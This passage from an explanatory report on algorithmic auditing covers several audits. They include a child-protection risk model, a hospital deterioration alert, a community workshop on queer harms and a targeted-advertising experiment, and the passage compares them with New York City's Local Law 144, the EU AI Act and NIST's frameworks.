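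The developers deliberately left indigenous status out of the model, but it still predicted higher risk for indigenous children than for other children (1.0 against 0.78). These figures are probably ratios to a reference group, like the audit's other comparisons, because an average risk of 1.0 would mean that every indigenous child was certain to be separated. If so, the model rated indigenous children as high-risk about 1.3 times as often as other children. Leaving out indigenous status made this disparity harder to monitor. The auditors recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only.

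For migrant children, the concern was that risk scores might be too low, which could deny them support if alerts lead to it. The model rated children with national citizenship as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, but many migrant children have no national identification number and so are probably under-represented in the records. Predicted risk rose as parents' education and municipal income fell, and children with a relative who had passed through the agency were almost nine times as likely to be rated high-risk.

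A gap in predicted risk does not prove that the predictions are wrong. Indigenous children may actually have entered separation programmes more often, and the auditor would then have to ask whether those separations were justified. Before the audit, Eticas, the auditing company, had already warned publicly that the model would work as a poverty detector. Outsiders cannot check its conclusions while the report is secret and the country is anonymous.

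The developers excluded children aged 16 and 17, and children without parental information, from the training and test data, but the system still scored them every month. An auditor who saw only the test results could not have measured how well the system worked for these children.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not know whether the ministry adopted any of their recommendations. They contrast this with their company's audit of Robot Laura, which was published in full in 2021. Robot Laura is a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may deteriorate. In records from one hospital, 67.9 percent of its high-risk predictions for men aged 18 to 39 were correct, compared with only 39.3 percent for women of the same age. The system was also more likely to miss young women who later died. The 2,874 records from one hospital are not enough to establish how the system performs in the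 40 centres that had used it, but staff there can read the findings because the report is public.

### Harms that a community recognises

Both of those audits started from data. Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, started from experience. At a conference workshop in 2025, 16 queer participants with backgrounds in AI research or policy split into four groups, and each group had 30 minutes to examine one case:

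- a mental health chatbot for queer youth, trained on transcripts of therapy
- a free chatbot that sells advertising based on what users confide in it
- a model that removes "sexually explicit" images from social media
- the work of people who label hateful content to train such models

The groups sorted harms with a scheme designed for children's online risks. *Content* harms come from what a system produces or removes, *conduct* harms from behaviour it encourages, *contact* harms from connections it makes or breaks, and *contract* harms from the terms on which people use it or work on it. The groups also considered at which stage of development each harm began.

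In all four cases, participants traced harms to problem definition and data collection. For instance, somebody decided what "sexually explicit" meant before anyone trained a model to detect it. Therapy transcripts may reflect the views of a profession that long treated homosexuality as an illness. No test of outputs would reveal the harm in the fourth case, because the people harmed are workers who read homophobic abuse for low pay. Some of them live in countries where explaining their distress could expose them to prosecution.

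Participants listed complaints but also acknowledged that a chatbot's benefits may outweigh its harms for a young person who cannot safely see a therapist.

The clustering is weaker evidence than it looks. The worksheet took participants through every stage with questions such as "Who decided this problem needs solving?", which encourages them to find harms at each one. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain why the groups agreed. They also had no technical audit for comparison, and the cases were types of system, not specific products. An auditor can use a workshop like this to decide what to test, but not to estimate how often a particular chatbot causes a given harm.

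### Auditing users' reactions

In *Sociotechnical Audits*, Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) propose auditing an algorithm and its users together. They tried this on targeted advertising, with 244 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks. In the first week, the extension recorded the adverts each person received. In the second, it replaced each person's adverts with those meant for a randomly chosen partner.

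On a seven-point scale, participants' average interest was 3.89 for adverts targeted at them and 2.74 for adverts that were not. Their feeling that the adverts represented them averaged 4.10 and 2.77 respectively. Targeting therefore made a difference, although even people's own adverts scored close to neutral. The differences appeared larger for women, non-binary people and people of colour, so these users might lose more than others from a ban on targeting that protected everyone's privacy.

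More surprisingly, people seemed to get used to the wrong adverts. After a week of exposure, interest in their partner's adverts was 16.9 percent higher than before, while interest in their own was 1.6 percent lower. Lam and colleagues infer that targeting may succeed partly because people become familiar with the adverts, which would weaken the case for collecting so much personal data. This inference is tentative because their overall statistical test found a significant change between the weeks only in whether people recognised adverts, not in interest or representation. Also, no group kept its own adverts for both weeks, and participants probably still saw their usual ones on their phones.

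Auditors cannot always experiment on users. As Lam and colleagues note, randomly assigning different algorithms to judges in real sentencing decisions would be unethical, which is one reason researchers have instead studied laypeople making decisions with invented stakes.

| Audit | What the auditors worked with | What the design can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection system | Internal data | Which children the model rates highly, misses or never learned about | Whether alerts helped or hurt the children |
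| *Queering the Audits* | Participants' experience and four written cases | Which harms to look for, and where they might begin | How often a given product causes them |
| Lam and colleagues | The browsers of paid volunteers | How people react when the adverts change | Why the algorithm chose an advert, or what happens after two weeks |

In a fuller audit of the child protection system, families could describe the harms they fear, analysts could test for those harms in the data, and a staged introduction could show whether alerts change what caseworkers do.

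### New York City's Local Law 144

No law required any of these audits. New York City created such a requirement in 2021 with Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices.

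The audit centres on one number, the same comparison that lies behind the 80 percent guideline:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

A ratio below 0.8 falls short of the guideline, but the law itself sets no minimum, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Audits* (2025). Under this law, an employer may publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

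When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, though the employer may use the scores very differently. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, of whom 15 are men and 5 are women. The published impact ratio would be 1.0, while the ratio for interviews would be 0.33.

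The law covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. It leaves out disability, age and pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that attributes these omissions partly to industry lobbying. Auditors may also omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which often removes Native Hawaiians and American Indians from the results.

Missing information causes a larger problem. Of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83 percent lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, they calculated the range of possible selection rates for a group if everyone with missing information belonged to it:

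selected / (applicants + missing) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) / (applicants + missing)

For example, if a group has 100 known applicants, of whom 40 advance, and the best-served group has a selection rate of 50 percent, the reported impact ratio is 0.8. If another 50 applicants left the form blank, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150, and its impact ratio from 0.53 to 1.2. By this method, 70 percent of the ratios could fall below 0.8. The researchers concede that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28 percent.

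Even without this adjustment, 53 percent of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. Other audits gave almost no information about real hiring, including one that used scores from a random number generator as its test data. The law also lets auditors pool records from several employers and kinds of job, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions. Pooling can also hide disparities. In the pymetrics records, an acceptable overall ratio concealed much larger racial gaps in some positions.

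### Compliance and official reviews

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe this as fewer than 5 percent of covered employers, but nobody knows how many of the 391 the law covered. The law applies to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. A company that posts nothing may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have concluded that its recruiters still make the real decision. The study's title refers to this uncertainty.

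Audit reports were hard to find even when they existed. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching because the city kept no public collection, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. They found both 2023 and 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 cases that had a 2023 report, although the law requires a yearly audit. They knew of no enforcement action.

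In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. The city department that enforces the law promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells the audits that the law requires and would gain from stricter enforcement.

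The department has since gained more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, among other steps, before the department contacts them. This suggests that the department is better able to enforce the law, but it is not evidence that more employers obey it.

### The European Union's AI Act

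The AI Act covers far more uses than hiring. According to Fry, it bans some practices, imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, requires transparency from others and leaves the rest unregulated. High-risk uses include recruitment, education, essential services, law enforcement and the courts. The company that develops a high-risk system, called the provider, must assess whether the system conforms to the Act before selling it and again after a substantial change. For most of these uses, the provider may do the assessment itself.

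Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. The data must also suit the people and setting the system is meant for. A provider who followed this rule would have had to address the absence of 16- and 17-year-olds from the child protection data. Under strict conditions, the article also allows providers to process sensitive information such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, which is similar to what the auditors recommended for indigenous status.

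Article 27 requires some organisations to complete a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a system. They must describe how and how often they will use it, who is likely to be affected, which harms those people risk, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if the harms occur, including how people can complain. This is the closest of these legal duties to the sociotechnical frame, because it covers the institution as well as the model. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use certain credit and insurance tools. An ordinary private employer with a high-risk hiring tool does not have to complete one. Organisations send the results to a supervisory authority, but the article does not require them to publish the full assessment.

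The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. As adopted, it required both articles to apply to uses such as hiring and public benefits from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties to December 2027 at the latest for such uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Anyone planning an audit should therefore check the dates in the current consolidated text.

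The tiers also leave out harms that arise outside the listed uses. Amazon's shopping assistant gave worse answers to questions asked in some dialects than in others, but shopping is not a high-risk use, so Article 10 would not apply. The Act bans systems that infer sexual orientation from biometric data, such as a face. That ban would not cover an advertiser that infers it from a man's browsing, though data protection law might. Pranav and colleagues are unsure which tier would cover the systems in their workshop.

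### NIST's voluntary frameworks

The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: *govern* (assign responsibility), *map* (describe the setting and possible harms), *measure* and *manage*. The Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, applies the framework to systems that produce text, images or sound, and lists twelve risks. One of them, "harmful bias or homogenization", includes performance disparities between groups or languages and outputs that are too uniform. Others concern degrading content, the integrity of information and environmental damage.

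The two documents cover more of the harms in the sociotechnical taxonomy than the laws do, but they are voluntary and don't define what counts as passing. Galdon Clavell and colleagues object that both NIST's framework and the AI Act use categories too abstract for an auditor to test directly. An office told to manage "harmful bias" still has to choose which component to test, which measure to use and what threshold to apply.

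| Harm | Local Law 144 | EU AI Act | NIST framework and profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity violations | Not covered | Bans a few practices, such as biometric inference of sexual orientation; may arise in an Article 27 assessment | Names bias and degrading content |
| Performance disparities | Only if they change who advances or scores above the median | Article 10 requires checks for bias in the data of high-risk systems | Names disparities between groups and languages |
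| Unfair allocation | Impact ratio by race and sex, for hiring and promotion only | High-risk duties for recruitment, credit, education and public services | Asks organisations to identify and measure it |
| Interpersonal harm | Notice to candidates | Bans most emotion recognition at work and school; Article 27 covers risks to those affected | Names privacy and people's reliance on AI |
| Downstream social effects | Not covered | Duties to assess systemic risks for the most capable general-purpose models | Names information integrity, uniform outputs and the environment |
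| Legal force | Binding | Binding, in stages | Voluntary |

Only one cell in the table contains a prescribed calculation, and it covers two traits in one kind of decision.

### Access and cost

A legal duty to audit achieves little if auditors cannot get the access and evidence they need. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that Local Law 144 leaves the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors without any legal backing may get no access at all. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records, but could not get access and published its method and human rights findings instead.

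Galdon Clavell and Magaard call the black box "largely a myth" because outsiders can study what happens to people without inspecting the model. Lam and colleagues' browser study supports this view. But the company's best findings depended on inside information. Parents could not have discovered which children were missing from the training data by comparing alerts with their neighbours.

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) considers a compromise, the *cooperative audit*, in which a platform gives auditors special access under rules that protect their independence. But the platform knows about the audit and could behave better while it lasts. Auditors who pose as ordinary advertisers avoid this problem, but they can use only the features that advertisers get, and the work takes a lot of money, effort and time.

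The cost of an audit varies with its design. At the rates Lam and colleagues report, payments to participants came to roughly $11,000, not including salaries or the cost of building the software. A 90-minute workshop is much cheaper. Galdon Clavell and Magaard could find fewer than twenty published independent evaluations from the past decade of systems in use in all of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and southern Asia. They say that their own audits used small teams and modest budgets, and that cost does not explain the shortage. They attribute it to the fact that nobody is required to pay for such evaluations. Their organisation does this work, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the low count is consistent with it.

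### Who pays, and who has to act

Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor, but lets companies with a stake in the result choose that auditor. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor who reports whether a tool "passed", sometimes when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published report of a tool failing. The auditor may be lenient, or clients may decline to publish failures. Readers cannot tell which, because they see only the reports that companies choose to post.

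Payment by a funder or ministry can cause the same problem, as the child protection audit shows. Galdon Clavell and Magaard therefore want contracts to guarantee, before there are any findings to suppress, that the results will be published. This would not make the auditor independent, but it would let other experts check the work.

Publishing an audit still does not oblige anyone to repair the system. The thirteen development projects that Eticas assessed in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region shared their code and data voluntarily, but a team that adopted every recommendation earned no certificate, contract or legal credit. Courts can intervene. In 2022 a court-ordered examination in Buenos Aires found that a facial recognition system meant to find fugitives had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional.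 Under the AI Act, a provider that learns its high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw or disable it. But where a rule requires only "appropriate measures", the provider can argue that it already complies.

### The case for narrow rules

That ambiguity is the best argument for a rule like Local Law 144. An inspector can check in minutes whether an employer has posted an audit from the past year with an impact ratio for each group. It is harder to check whether an employer has respected applicants' dignity, and a company accused of failing to do so could reasonably ask what the law had required of it.

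Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite an encouraging precedent from medicine. In 2005 medical journal editors refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance, and registrations on a major public register tripled within two years. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, the share with positive results fell from 57 percent before registration became mandatory to 8 percent afterwards, though other changes in research may explain part of the fall. The editors set one simple condition and could reject any paper that failed it, without having to define good science.

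New York's law has no equivalent of an editor, who sees every paper that researchers submit. The city does not know which employers use a covered tool, and the law is least precise about whom it covers. The low number of published audits is therefore poor evidence against narrow rules as such. The city could require every large employer to declare which hiring software it uses and to submit either an audit or a reason for not having one. Gerchick and colleagues recommend keeping audits in a central public collection and preserving old versions, and an inspector could also verify both.

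Galdon Clavell and Magaard reply that a precise rule can end up measuring whatever is easiest to measure, such as the median score or a ratio that ignores disability. Employers could also tune their software to meet the ratio without fixing the software's other faults. These are good reasons to choose a better number, such as the ratio among applicants who get interviews, and to report missing data beside it, but weaker reasons to replace the number with a general duty to be fair.

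When a harm has no good numerical measure, the law needs to be precise about procedure instead. It could require a benefits office to show claimants its list of demeaning patterns, publish their objections and answer each one in writing. An inspector could verify every step without measuring dignity. The office might still give poor answers, but claimants, journalists and judges could read them.
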